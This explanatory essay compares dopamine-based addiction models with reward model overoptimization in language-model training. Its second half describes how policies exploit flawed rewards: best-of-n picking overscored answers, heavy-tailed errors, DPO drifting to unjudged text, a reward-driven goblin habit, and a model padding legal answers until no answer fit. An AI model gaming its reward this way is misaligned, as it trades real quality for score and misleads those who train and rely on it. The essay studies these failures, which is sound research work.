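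A change in preference does not by itself prove that a value fell. Suppose both levers have a value of 1.162, as after 100 visits in the earlier example, and the experimenter halves one lever's R and D. With the floor, both values keep rising, but the reduced lever's rises half as fast. After 100 more visits to each, the values are 1.41 and 1.29, and an agent that chooses in proportion to value picks the full dose 52% of the time. Without the floor, the reduced lever's value halves, and the agent picks the full dose 67% of the time. A slight preference for the larger dose is therefore consistent with the floor, but a strong one that appears quickly is not.

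A defender of the model could also argue that the rats planned their choice using a separate record of what each lever delivers, while the critic's values kept rising undetected. The choice test can't rule this out, but it would mean that the inflated critic did not control the behaviour the model was meant to explain.

*Conditioned stimuli associated with cocaine* reports that rats choosing between cocaine infusions and grain pellets took the grain on about 70–80% of trials. But after the rats had stopped pressing for either reward, cues from the earlier training revived more cocaine seeking than grain seeking. This combination is a further difficulty for Redish's agent because it uses one value both to choose between rewards and to respond to cues.

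Effort alone is a poor measure of how much rats value cocaine. Rats do work very hard for the drug when each reward requires more work than the last, but *Cocaine Is Low on the Value Ladder of Rats* gives a simpler explanation than high value: cocaine is a stimulant, and doses taken close together build up and make the animals more active. When 23 rats had to wait ten minutes after each reward, long enough for the stimulant effect to wear off, the most work they would do for a dose of cocaine fell to about the most they would do for water sweetened with saccharin. Their effort for the sweet water did not change. A long history of drug use might still raise the drug's value further, as Redish's model predicts.

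Dopamine measurements fit the model better. *Experience-dependent effects of cocaine self-administration/conditioning on prefrontal and accumbens dopamine responses* reports that, after limited training, cocaine raised dopamine in the nucleus accumbens more in the presence of cocaine cues than in the presence of cues that signalled no reward. If expectation cancelled the drug's signal, the response should have been smaller with the cocaine cues. Dopamine fell when a cocaine cue accompanied a lever press that brought no drug. This drop looks like a negative prediction error, but it is consistent with the corrected version of Redish's formula, which applies the floor only when the drug arrives.

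### Stimulating dopamine neurons directly

Drugs have many effects, so experimenters can study a dopamine surge on its own by activating dopamine neurons with light instead of giving a drug. Steinberg and colleagues used this method, called optogenetics.

Vincent Pascoli, Christian Lüscher and colleagues used this method in a study published in 2018. The mice pressed a lever to stimulate their own dopamine neurons. When the experimenters added an electric shock, only some of the mice kept pressing. In those mice, the connections from the orbitofrontal cortex (a region behind the forehead) to the dorsal striatum had strengthened. Weakening these connections reduced the pressing, and strengthening them in mice that had stopped made those mice press despite the shock.

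Repeated dopamine surges can thus lead some animals to accept punishment, even without a drug. This supports the general idea behind Redish's model, but the details fit less well. If each stimulation added an error that learning could not cancel, more stimulation should eventually have made every mouse persist, unless some mice learned far more slowly than others. And the change that mattered was in the dorsal striatum, which researchers usually assign to the actor or to deliberate choice, not in the ventral striatum, where they usually place the critic's values.

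The mice pressed a lever for the stimulation, but it could have acted as either a reward or a prediction error, since a positive δ strengthens whatever action came before it. The two are hard to distinguish even mathematically, because without a floor, adding a surge to δ has the same effect as increasing the reward. An experiment has to look for some other difference between them.

Millard, Hoang and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, used flashes of light to stimulate dopamine neurons in two groups of rats. One group received 20 flashes a second (20 Hz), which approximates how the neurons fire during a natural prediction error. The other received 50 Hz, which is faster than the neurons normally fire. Each burst lasted one second. The rats learned that one sound predicted stimulation and another predicted sugar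 pellets, and then learned to press one lever for stimulation and another for pellets.

When every press earned stimulation, both groups pressed. The experimenters then raised the requirement to an average of five presses and later ten. The five rats in the 50 Hz group kept working about as hard for stimulation as for sugar, while the six rats in the 20 Hz group largely stopped working for stimulation but still worked for sugar.

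In the last stage, the experimenters tested what the rats had learned about the sounds. They played each sound in turn while both levers were available but neither produced anything. A sound that made a rat press only the matching lever must have brought a particular reward to mind, whereas a sound that had only become valuable in general should have increased pressing on both levers. The pellet sound made rats in both groups press the pellet lever. The stimulation sound made the 50 Hz rats, but not the 20 Hz rats, press the stimulation lever. No sound increased pressing on both levers.

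The 20 Hz stimulation was strong enough to affect learning. Millard and colleagues put nine other rats through a blocking procedure and stimulated their dopamine neurons at 20 Hz as an expected food reward arrived. The rats learned about the added sound, which they would normally have ignored, much as the rats in Steinberg's earlier experiment had. After the experimenters made that food unpleasant by pairing it with illness, the rats responded less to the sound, which showed that the stimulation had led them to associate the sound with that specific food.

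The stimulation therefore acted as a teaching signal at 20 Hz and as a reward at 50 Hz. Recordings from seven neurons suggested that speed made the difference. Both frequencies produced a similar number of impulses over the full second, but the impulses came sooner at 50 Hz. In three rats, the faster stimulation also released more dopamine in the nucleus accumbens. These groups are small, and failing to find an effect in six rats is weaker evidence than finding one. Still, the pattern fits poorly with a theory in which dopamine directly gives cues value.

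The blocking result supports Redish's model by confirming that an added dopamine signal can keep an animal learning after it already predicts the reward. But if cocaine produced such a signal strongly enough at every dose, Panlilio's rats should have learned about the light. The 50 Hz stimulation resembles R more than D. Millard and colleagues point to earlier findings that error mechanisms regulate dopamine release from high-frequency stimulation just as they do for other rewards. The brain can therefore learn to expect this stimulation, which makes it poor evidence for an error that no prediction can cancel. Millard and colleagues suggest that people may take drugs to obtain a particular experience, rather than because the actions and cues leading to the drug have gained value.

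### A critic that stops distinguishing cues

*Cocaine exposure shifts the balance of associative encoding* (Takahashi, Roesch and colleagues, 2007) found that neurons in the ventral striatum responded more weakly to cues in rats that had been given cocaine. If cocaine inflated the critic, these responses might be expected to be stronger. The experimenters injected nine rats with cocaine every day for two weeks and thirteen others with salt water. About four weeks later, they began recording from single neurons while the rats learned the odour task described earlier, with sugar and quinine. Once a rat had learned which odour meant which liquid, the experimenters swapped the pairings.

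| Neurons that responded differently to the two odours | Salt-water rats | Cocaine rats |
|---|---|---|
| Ventral striatum, all | 30% | 17% |
| Ventral striatum, stronger response to quinine odour | 26% | 12% |
| Dorsolateral striatum, all | 15% | 22% |
| Dorsolateral striatum, stronger response to sugar odour | 9% | 16% |

The ventral striatum lost much of its ability to distinguish the odours, mostly among neurons that preferred the quinine odour. Responses in the dorsolateral striatum persisted and were slightly stronger. The surviving ventral responses were also less flexible. After the swap, 24 of the 39 quinine-preferring neurons in control rats changed their preference to match the odours' new meanings, compared with 2 of 7 in cocaine rats.

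The ventral result comes from only four cocaine-treated rats, and the overall drop from 30% to 17% only just reached statistical significance. Experimenters injected the cocaine, and no odour in the task predicted it. Takahashi and colleagues caution that voluntary drug use might affect the region differently, and that the loss might be limited to cues unrelated to drugs. They also suggest that the strong quinine may have hidden a change in how the region responds to rewards.

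A year later, *Silencing the Critics* proposed two interpretations of these recordings based on the actor-critic architecture. In both, the critic has lost a function rather than come to overestimate value.

One reading is that the critic now gives every state the same value. If that value is c, then

δ = r + c − c = r

and the error signal contains nothing but the immediate reward. (A value model that gave every partial response the same score would likewise reduce δ at each token to the reward there.) Consider again the rat that sees a light, presses a lever, hears a click and walks to a spout to drink. With a flat critic, δ is 1 at the drink on every trial and 0 everywhere else. The lever press never gets any credit, because the click is worth no more than the light. Walking to the spout gets stronger on every trial and never stops getting stronger, because nothing ever predicts the drink.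 A critic without useful values can therefore produce a runaway habit from ordinary rewards, with no surge from a drug and no inflated value anywhere.

The other reading is that the error signal is lost. The actor's propensities then do not change, regardless of the consequences of its actions, so the rat can carry out old habits but cannot use δ to correct them or learn new ones.

The rats' behaviour fits the flat critic better. In the recorded sessions, cocaine rats learned new odour pairs in an average of 70 trials and control rats in 72, so the cocaine rats could still learn. The sugar came within about a second and a half of the response, soon enough for immediate reward to drive much of the learning. The cocaine rats did have trouble with the swap, learning it in 65% of sessions compared with 80% for the controls. A flat critic could explain that too, because sugar would have kept strengthening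 the old response long after a normal rat's prediction errors had died away, leaving more to unlearn. But a planning system could have done the learning under either reading, and the researchers who proposed the two readings considered both compatible with the data.

*Previous Cocaine Exposure Makes Rats Hypersensitive to Both Delay and Reward Magnitude* (Roesch, Takahashi and colleagues, 2007) reports that about six weeks after a two-week course of cocaine, rats reacted more strongly than usual to both the delay before a reward and its size. A learner guided mainly by immediate reward would react the same way.

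### Dopamine neurons after cocaine

The two readings imply different activity in dopamine neurons. If the critic is flat, the neurons should respond fully to a reward even when the animal expects it, not respond to the cue before it, and show no drop in firing when an expected reward does not come. If the error signal is lost, they should hardly respond at all.

*Expectancy-Related Changes in Dopaminergic Error Signals Are Impaired by Cocaine Self-Administration* (2019) reports recordings that partly fit each prediction. The rats had learned to give themselves cocaine and had then gone at least a month without it. When an expected reward failed to arrive, their dopamine neurons did not reduce their firing. Learning also had less effect than usual on the neurons' responses to rewards and cues. A flatter critic would produce these results. But unexpected rewards triggered smaller and less precisely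 timed bursts than normal. Flat values cannot explain this because they do not change the reward term r. The paper's interpretation is that cocaine use had made information about expected rewards, including their size and timing, less accurate.

The missing drop in firing is the closest match to Redish's floor in these recordings. A critic that never receives negative errors can only raise its values. But the missing error concerned ordinary rewards, long after the last dose, and the bursts that would raise values were also weaker. This might imply a general failure to learn from disappointment, but it does not imply that the drug is overvalued.

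People with cocaine addiction also show weaker prediction errors, but apparently for a different reason. *How Cocaine Rewires Brain's Reward System*, from Neuroscience News, summarizes a study by Anna Konova and colleagues that found weaker errors in the ventral striatum and orbitofrontal cortex. The study traced them to the response to the reward received, not the reward expected. In the formula's terms, the rat recordings suggest a problem mainly with V, and the human recordings suggest one mainly with r.

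Drug cues have different effects from sugar cues. *Imbalanced Decision Hierarchy in Addicts Emerging from Drug-Hijacked Dopamine Spiraling Circuit* describes measurements by Ingo Willuhn and colleagues in rats that took cocaine over three weeks. Drug cues triggered dopamine release in the ventral striatum after very little training, but in the dorsolateral striatum only after a great deal. Damage to the ventral striatum prevented the dorsolateral signal from developing on the same side of the brain. This order is what we would expect if the ventral striatum acts as a critic that trains an actor in the dorsolateral striatum. The ventral striatum may continue to signal drug cues strongly while signaling other cues more weakly, which could reconcile the drug and sugar findings. Redish later suggested that the brain normalizes its values, so that a growing drug value pushes all others towards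 zero. That would produce this pattern, but so would damage to the circuits that handle ordinary rewards. Recording responses to both kinds of cue in the same animals would help to distinguish the two explanations.

### Whether dopamine carries δ at all

All of these interpretations assume that dopamine is the critic's error signal, which a good deal of experimental evidence supports. *Midbrain dopamine neurons compute inferred and cached value prediction errors* notes that briefly stimulating likely dopamine neurons can substitute for a positive error, and briefly inhibiting them can substitute for a negative one. The effect of inhibition matters for Redish's floor because it means an animal can learn from a drop in dopamine activity.

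The same paper examines whether the dopamine signal is the temporal-difference error. In temporal-difference learning, a cue has value only if the animal has experienced it followed by reward or by something already valuable. The experimenters taught rats, without reward, that one cue led to another, and then paired the second cue with food. Dopamine neurons then responded to the first cue too, although nothing valuable had ever followed it, so the rats must have inferred its value. If the dopamine signal draws on inference, it need not come from a store of habitual values, and a drug that corrupted it could also affect planning, which Redish's original mechanism does not affect.

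Dopamine neurons also don't all behave alike. Sarpong, Kitano and colleagues found some in the ventral tegmental area of rats that fired more when an expected reward didn't come and less when an unexpected one arrived, the opposite of δ. The resulting rise in dopamine was related to how the rats switched to pursuing the next reward. A drug that raised dopamine everywhere would amplify both kinds of signal, which a single D cannot represent.

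Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson have long argued that dopamine controls the incentive salience of cues rather than teaching values, the idea behind the salience model of Zhang and colleagues. In an experiment that Mike Robinson and Berridge published in 2013, rats learned to avoid a lever that signalled a mouthful of intensely salty water. When the experimenters then gave the rats a strong appetite for salt, they approached the lever at once, before tasting the salty water again. The critic's stored values could not have changed by then, because it had no new errors to learn from. On the salience view, a drug could make its cues compelling while the critic's predictions stayed accurate, and a rat could reasonably choose grain over cocaine and still respond more to cocaine cues.

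Some researchers doubt that drugs need dopamine to be rewarding. The best-known evidence comes from the 1980s, when Hugh Pettit and colleagues destroyed dopamine connections in the nucleus accumbens of rats and found that the rats took much less cocaine but continued to take heroin. But Julie Corre, Lüscher and colleagues reported in 2018 that inhibiting dopamine neurons stopped mice from taking heroin, so the matter is not settled. The evidence that cocaine can be rewarding without dopamine is weaker. *Cocaine reward and locomotion stimulation in mice with reduced dopamine transporter expression* found that mice with very little of the protein that cocaine blocks still preferred a place where they had received the drug. But these mice still had dopamine and some of the protein, so the finding does not show that cocaine can reward an animal without dopamine.

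Newer theories give dopamine a different role. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that it helps animals look back from an important event to find its likely causes, instead of forward from a cue to its expected reward. Francesca Greenstreet, Marcus Stephenson-Jones and colleagues reported in 2025 that dopamine in the tail of the mouse striatum signals an error about actions, which is large when the animal does something it does not usually do in that situation. This signal strengthened repeated links between sounds and movements regardless of their value, although it could not by itself teach the mice which choice earned a reward. If drugs act on this signal, they could entrench a habit through repetition even if the critic did not overvalue anything. How quickly dopamine signals adjust when a reward changes in value also remains "actively debated" (Willuhn,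 2024).

### What survives of the inflated critic

The claim that a drug drives its own value up without limit has no good experimental support. With cocaine, the drug for which Redish built the model, rats showed blocking and learned from a reduced dose. Despite the blocking result, a small D could still produce runaway growth over a long enough history. But the reduced-dose result is hard to reconcile with the model's floor on the prediction error, which runaway growth requires.

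The experiments better support a more modest claim, that a drug could raise the value of its cues by a limited amount, or relative to everything else, as the revised models allow. Extra dopamine can keep an animal learning about cues for a reward it already predicts, and some animals will accept punishment to obtain that dopamine. None of the experiments shows that such overvaluation is the main cause of compulsive use, and the choice experiments suggest that many rats with a history of cocaine use do not overvalue the drug.

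The recordings most strongly support the claim that cocaine leaves the critic less able to distinguish one state from another. Redish did not make this claim. In Redish's model, the drug makes the critic's evaluation too high, whereas this damage makes it less informative. In both cases, the damage is internal and corrupts the signal that trains the actor.

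## How a policy exploits a learned reward model

A language model's reward model usually stays fixed while the policy changes, so training doesn't damage it the way drugs corrupt a dopamine critic. But it was trained on a limited number of comparisons, and some of its scores are wrong from the start. Picking the highest-scoring responses, or training a policy to produce them, favours responses whose scores are too high.

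The proxy reward is the reward model's score, and the gold reward is the quality that score stands in for. Overoptimization occurs when further optimization still raises the proxy reward but lowers the gold reward. It can happen in best-of-n sampling, which doesn't train the policy or use a value model, so errors in a value model cannot be the basic cause.

### Choosing the best of 100

Suppose the gold rewards of a policy's responses to a prompt are normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The reward model's score is the gold reward plus an independent error with the same distribution. The errors average zero, but a mediocre response with an error of +2 gets the same score as an excellent response with no error.

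If we now draw 100 responses and keep the one with the highest score, that score averages about 3.55. This is because the largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51, and the scores have a standard deviation of √2. The response is chosen for its total score, and gold reward and error vary equally, so each contributes half of that total on average, or about 1.77.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule. If both means are zero and both distributions are normal, then among responses with score u,

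average gold reward = u × Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(error)]

With an error variance of 3, the winner's score would average 5.02 and its gold reward only 1.25.

The score therefore exaggerates the winner's quality, but the winner is still much better than a random response, which averages 0, and drawing more responses improves it further. The table shows this. Its last column shows the effect of a different kind of error, where the score equals the gold reward except that one response in 1,000 gets a bonus of 20 regardless of its quality.

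| Responses drawn | Winner's score, normal error | Winner's gold reward, normal error | Winner's gold reward, rare bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.52 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.27 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 1.37 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 1.50 |

When errors are normally distributed, the gap between score and quality keeps growing, but quality never falls. An imperfect score is therefore not enough to produce overoptimization. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives a simpler example, in which the error is the same for every response and so never changes which one best-of-n picks. The harm depends on how the errors relate to the responses that optimization favours.

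### Rare, very large errors

The rare bonus does lower quality. A group of 10 responses includes one with the bonus only 1% of the time, so selection almost always picks the best response. A group of 1,000 includes at least one 63% of the time, and that response is selected even if it is poor. In a group of 10,000, quality recovers slightly because about ten responses have the bonus and the best of them is selected.

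This recovery depends on every bonus being the same size, but heavy-tailed errors can be arbitrarily large. An error is heavy-tailed if the probability that it exceeds x shrinks more slowly than any decaying exponential function of x as x grows. When the sum of two independent heavy-tailed quantities is very large, one extreme value usually accounts for most of it. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes selection that keeps only the responses scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of the gold reward and has a sufficiently heavier tail, raising the threshold eventually selects only for larger errors, and the average gold reward returns to its value without selection. If the error's tail is light enough and the gold reward has no upper limit, the average gold reward instead grows without bound.

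Policy training has a similar weakness. In the rare-bonus example, a policy could raise the frequency of bonus responses from 0.1% to 10%. This would add 1.98 to its average score at a KL divergence of only 0.37 nats, without improving its responses. Shifting the whole distribution of gold rewards up by 1.98 would require a divergence of 1.96 nats. The KL penalty would therefore be about five times as large for the real improvement as for the false one.

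Kwa and colleagues prove that when a reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, some policies can have arbitrarily high average proxy reward and arbitrarily small KL divergence from the starting policy, but no better gold reward than the starting policy. They call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The proof doesn't show that training will find such policies. Kwa and colleagues think that under an ordinary KL penalty, the reward and the divergence would more likely grow together, which could allow real improvement.

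They also looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling, with 7 billion. Starling's scores for 16,000 responses from a chat model looked roughly normal. Its scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens were harder to classify but consistent with a light tail. The researchers then searched for token sequences that Starling would score unusually highly. The best one was so improbable under the chat model that a policy producing it 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of about 13 nats from that model. The policy's average score would rise by less than 0.03. Light-tailed scores suggest light-tailed errors, so these results are mildly reassuring about those two reward models.

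When the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, optimization can fail to improve quality at all. But if the errors are independent of quality, favouring higher scores can't push average quality below its starting level. Average quality can fall below that level only if the errors tend to raise the scores of worse responses relative to better ones.

### Errors that grow away from the training data

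Gao and colleagues use answer length as an example of how a reward model could come to favour worse responses. Among ordinary answers, longer ones may be better because they include more of what the reader needs. A reward model trained on such answers could learn that longer is always better, although beyond some length extra text only gets in the way.

For example, let L be an answer's length in standard deviations above the average, and suppose its gold reward is L − L²/4. Most of the answers in the comparisons have lengths between −1 and 1. Longer answers are better throughout that range, so the reward model learns to give each answer a score of L. The gold reward reaches its maximum of 1 at L = 2, then falls to 0 at L = 4 and −3 at L = 6, where the score is 6. The reward model's error is L²/4, which is at most 1/4 for most of the training answers but exceeds the score itself once L passes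 4.

This example also shows why researchers often plot the gold reward against the square root of the KL divergence. If lengths are normally distributed, moving the distribution up by m standard deviations produces a KL divergence of m²/2 nats, so the square root of the divergence is proportional to the size of the shift. The gold reward changes by m − m²/4, which rises and then falls as m increases.

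### The experiment by Gao and colleagues

To observe overoptimization directly, researchers have to measure the gold reward repeatedly during optimization, and paying people for that many judgments is expensive. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI instead used the scores of a 6-billion-parameter reward model, trained on human preferences, as the gold reward. They labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the response with the higher gold score as the preferred one. They held back 10% of these comparisons for testing and used the rest to train smaller proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters.

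They then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n sampling or reinforcement learning with PPO. Most of the reinforcement learning runs had no KL penalty. They set the starting policy's average reward to zero, so the results measure gains over that policy. The gold reward rose at first and later fell, while the proxy reward kept rising.

With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, these formulas fit the gold reward:

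best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficients α and β are positive, estimated from the data, and different for the two methods. Roughly, α describes the early gain and β the strength of the decline. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it at n = 60,000, where it predicted the gold reward well. This is better evidence for the formula than a good fit to the data used to choose it. The reinforcement learning formula has an infinite slope at d = 0, so they expected it to fail close to the starting point.

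If α = 1 and β = 0.25, for example, the best-of-n gain peaks at d = 2, where it equals 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1. The KL divergence at that point is 4 nats, which corresponds to n of about 147. The gain returns to zero at d = 4, or 16 nats, which would take about 24 million draws. With the same coefficients, the reinforcement learning curve would peak at d of about 20 and return to zero at about 55, because log d grows much more slowly than d. The real coefficients differ, so this example compares only the shapes of the curves.

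Some later accounts omit the logarithm. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment*, a survey by Raheja and Pochhi (2026), gives a formula for reinforcement learning with one term in √KL and another in KL, which is the best-of-n shape. With the illustrative coefficients, that formula would put the peak at d = 2 instead of 20.

Larger proxy reward models gave better results. For best-of-n, both coefficients changed smoothly as the proxy grew. For reinforcement learning, a single α worked for all sizes and β fell as the proxy grew, so a larger reward model allowed more optimization before quality declined. More comparisons also helped, but with fewer than about 2,000, the proxies hardly did better than chance. Four passes over the same 2,000 comparisons did not help, but one pass over 8,000 different ones helped substantially.

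The larger policy, with 6 billion parameters, did not exploit the proxy more than the smaller one. It started out better and gained less from optimization, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between its proxy and gold rewards was about the same. Gao and colleagues tested only two policy sizes and did not expect either policy to be capable of deliberately manipulating the reward model, so their result is weak evidence about much more capable systems.

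Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. KL divergence is a poor way to compare how hard two methods have optimized, because it also counts changes in the policy that are unrelated to the reward. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy reward, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

Gao and colleagues attribute the eventual fall in gold reward mainly to responses unlike those in the reward model's training data, as in the length example. They rule out normally distributed, independent errors as the only cause, because such errors would never make the gold reward fall. The curves alone do not prove their explanation, since rare large errors can also produce a peak. Both formulas eventually drop below zero, which independent errors could not cause, but a formula is weak evidence about what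 happens beyond the data.

Individual questions do not follow the average curve closely. One riddle from the experiment is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With a small proxy of 12 million parameters, the best of 10 responses was "A sponge", the correct answer. The best of 100 was an answer about a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score from 0.48 to −0.34. The best of 30,000 was an answer about a pothole, which raised the proxy score to 0.95 and the gold score to 0.55.

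The gold model therefore scored the pothole above the sponge, which most people would not do. The gold model is a learned approximation of human judgment, and the experiment measures only how far the proxies depart from that model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that optimization can also exploit the difference between the labels and what people want, which their design leaves out. They also warn that the results might not apply to human judgment, because reward models tend to resemble one another.

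### How many comparisons support how much optimization

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons helped but did not find a neat formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They conclude that the achievable gain in gold reward grows roughly as

√min{log M, K}

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence the policy may use. Whichever is smaller, log M or K, sets the limit.

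The argument resembles the best-of-100 example. Imagine a large collection of possible responses, with independent, normally distributed gold rewards that have a standard deviation of σ. M comparisons involve at most 2M responses and give no information about the rest. If a fraction p of all responses is relevant to a given prompt, the comparisons cover about 2pM of the relevant ones at most. The policy cannot expect to do better than pick the best of those, and the best of N normal draws beats the average by at most σ√(2 log N). A separate argument shows that a policy with KL divergence K can gain at most σ√(2K). Together, these give

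gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

Aouad and colleagues also construct a set of comparisons and a proxy that come within a constant factor of this limit. The same form of limit applies when the comparisons contain random mistakes.

Because of the logarithm, extra data raises the ceiling slowly. With σ and p equal to 1 and K large, the ceiling is 3.77 for 600 comparisons and 5.16 for 300,000, an increase of only 37% for 500 times as much data. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in step with log(pM), so ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by about 2.3 nats, which in best-of-n means about ten times as many draws.

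They tested the formula with a gold reward model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. A separate language model wrote 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, and the gold model compared them in pairs. They trained proxies on between 600 and 300,000 of these comparisons. They then generated 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, tried best-of-n with many values of n, and recorded the highest average gold reward reached with each proxy.

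For the 0.6-billion-parameter proxy and comparisons without random mistakes, √log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold reward, log M 99.0%, √M 80.3% and M 57.1%. A statistical test could not distinguish √log M from log M for this proxy, but the evidence for √log M was clearer with the two larger proxies. Across all three sizes, √log M explained between 97.0% and 99.2% of the variation without random mistakes. With random mistakes, it explained between 94.7% and 96.3% for the two smaller proxies, the only sizes with reported results.

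This is strong evidence that the benefit of more comparisons grows very slowly, and weaker evidence for the exact square root. The experiment used no human labels and trained no policies. A second optimization method, which imitates reinforcement learning with a KL penalty, only reweighted the same 8,192 responses. Because the fit uses each proxy's best result, it describes peak quality but not how steeply quality falls afterwards.

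### Overoptimization without a separate reward model

Some methods train the policy directly on preference comparisons, without first training a reward model. The best known is direct preference optimization (DPO). It relies on a mathematical property of the usual training objective, the average reward minus β times the KL divergence. If π is the best possible policy for that objective and π₀ is the starting policy, the reward must equal

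r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)] + a term that is the same for every response to x

Only differences between scores affect the predicted preferences, so the last term cancels. DPO replaces the reward model's score with the remaining expression and trains the policy to predict the labellers' choices, so the policy serves as its own reward model.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found that these methods overoptimize too. The researchers trained models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two related methods, IPO and SLiC. Instead of a gold reward, they measured how often GPT-4 preferred the model's summary to the one in the dataset. As they allowed more KL divergence, this win rate rose and then fell. With the loosest limits, models often did best after seeing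 only a quarter of the training data, then got worse. The smallest model overoptimized almost at once, while the largest showed little or no overoptimization with IPO.

The reinforcement learning formula from Gao and colleagues fitted these win rates well, but a quadratic in d, the form of their best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The results are therefore stronger evidence that the win rate rises and then falls as d increases than that the formula needs a logarithm.

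Rafailov and colleagues attribute the failure to the fact that many different policies fit the same comparisons equally well. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, A, B and C. One labeller preferred A to B, another preferred B to A, and nobody saw C. DPO's training objective then requires only that the policy raise or lower the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. A policy that splits its probability equally between A and B meets this requirement, but so does one that puts almost all of its probability on C. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of possible text, so a policy can fit them and still favour responses that nobody judged. In a small simulated task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences outside the data and made the sequences in the data less likely.

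In this case, the error comes from how the policy itself generalizes from the comparisons, because there is no separate evaluator to misjudge new text during training. Overoptimization therefore requires only a limited set of judgments and a policy that can produce text those judgments don't cover, not two networks.

### Two cases from 2026

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains why its chatbot began to mention goblins so often. Use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after GPT-5.1 launched. A "Nerdy" personality that users could select produced 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI checked, a training reward meant to encourage that personality scored outputs that mentioned goblins or gremlins higher than other outputs for the same task.

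The habit also spread to responses without the Nerdy setting, although the reward applied only when that setting was on. OpenAI suggests that later training reused some of the model's own goblin-filled outputs, which reinforced the habit. OpenAI removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had already started training and showed the same habit.

OpenAI does not say whether this reward came from a learned model or from written rules, and it reports no decline in the answers other than the goblins. The case is clear evidence of training amplifying a quirk in a reward, but not of the fall in quality that defines overoptimization.

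Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained a language model with 8 billion parameters on yes-or-no legal questions, using a hand-written reward rather than a learned one. Their formula rewarded citations, legal jargon and length, regardless of whether the answer was right. The reward rose steadily during training, while accuracy on 320 test questions fell from 50% to 7.2%.

Most of this drop came from missing answers. The share of responses with a properly formatted answer fell from 90% to 10.9%. The model could write at most 256 tokens, but the formula kept rewarding length beyond that limit, so responses grew until they left no room for the answer at the end. Sahoo and Shenk could not tell whether the model had also learned to avoid committing to an answer. When it did answer, it was right 65.7% of the time, compared with 55.6% before training, but it gave only about 35 answers.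 The experiment shows that a policy can fail badly when its reward measures only appearances. It can't show that a reward model trained on human preferences would have the same flaw, because human labellers would probably have noticed the missing answers.

### Where developers still use learned reward models

Some language-model training now works without a learned reward model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes three sources of reward. In mathematics and coding, developers can use a program that checks the final answer or runs tests on the code. For qualities that a simple program can't check, such as helpfulness or tone, they use either a reward model trained on human preferences or the judgments of another AI model. DPO and similar methods use preference comparisons without a separate reward model.

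Wang and colleagues call training from human feedback and related methods central to steering large models. Learned reward models therefore remain important in 2026, mainly for open-ended work, but their share is unclear, and the paper does not estimate how much training uses each source of reward. An AI judge has much the same weakness as a learned reward model, since the policy can learn to satisfy its biases. A program that checks answers is less likely to reward a wrong one, but if it ignores the reasoning, it gives a lucky guess the same reward as a sound proof.

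## Why the reward model is not the critic of the training algorithm

A policy in training can exploit a learned reward model, an AI judge or a hand-written formula. Each of these supplies r in the prediction error, δ = r + V(new) − V(old). The critic supplies the two V terms, which in language-model training come from the value model. The striatal critic therefore corresponds to the value model, and the reward model corresponds to whatever signals to the dopamine neurons that a reward has arrived.

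| Job | In the brain | In PPO training |
|---|---|---|
| Choose actions | Dorsolateral striatum | Policy |
| Supply the reward, r | Inputs to the dopamine neurons from the brainstem and hypothalamus | Reward model, or a program that checks answers |
| Predict future reward, V | Ventral striatum | Value model |
| Compute the error, δ | Midbrain dopamine neurons | Arithmetic in the training code |

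Neuroscientists define the critic slightly differently. *Tamping Ramping*, a paper on dopamine signals in the nucleus accumbens, uses "critic" only for the structure that holds the state values, whereas *Silencing the Critics* also includes the calculation of δ. Under both definitions, the reward comes from outside the critic.

Supplying reward and predicting it also require different knowledge. The reward for a finished answer doesn't depend on which model wrote it, but the value of a half-finished answer depends on which model will finish it. In *Bringing Value Models Back*, Shan, Zhong and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-5 to estimate how often a particular 8-billion-parameter model would go on to solve a problem, given part of its solution. Language models judge finished answers well, but GPT-5's estimates had a mean squared error of 0.129, even though the prompt included the smaller model's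 size and average success rate. An 8-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained for the task had an error of 0.051.

### Overoptimization without a value model

Gao and colleagues found that the gold reward rose and then fell as n grew in best-of-n sampling. This method has no value model, so value-model error can't explain the result. DPO doesn't use a value model either, and Rafailov and colleagues found that it also overoptimizes.

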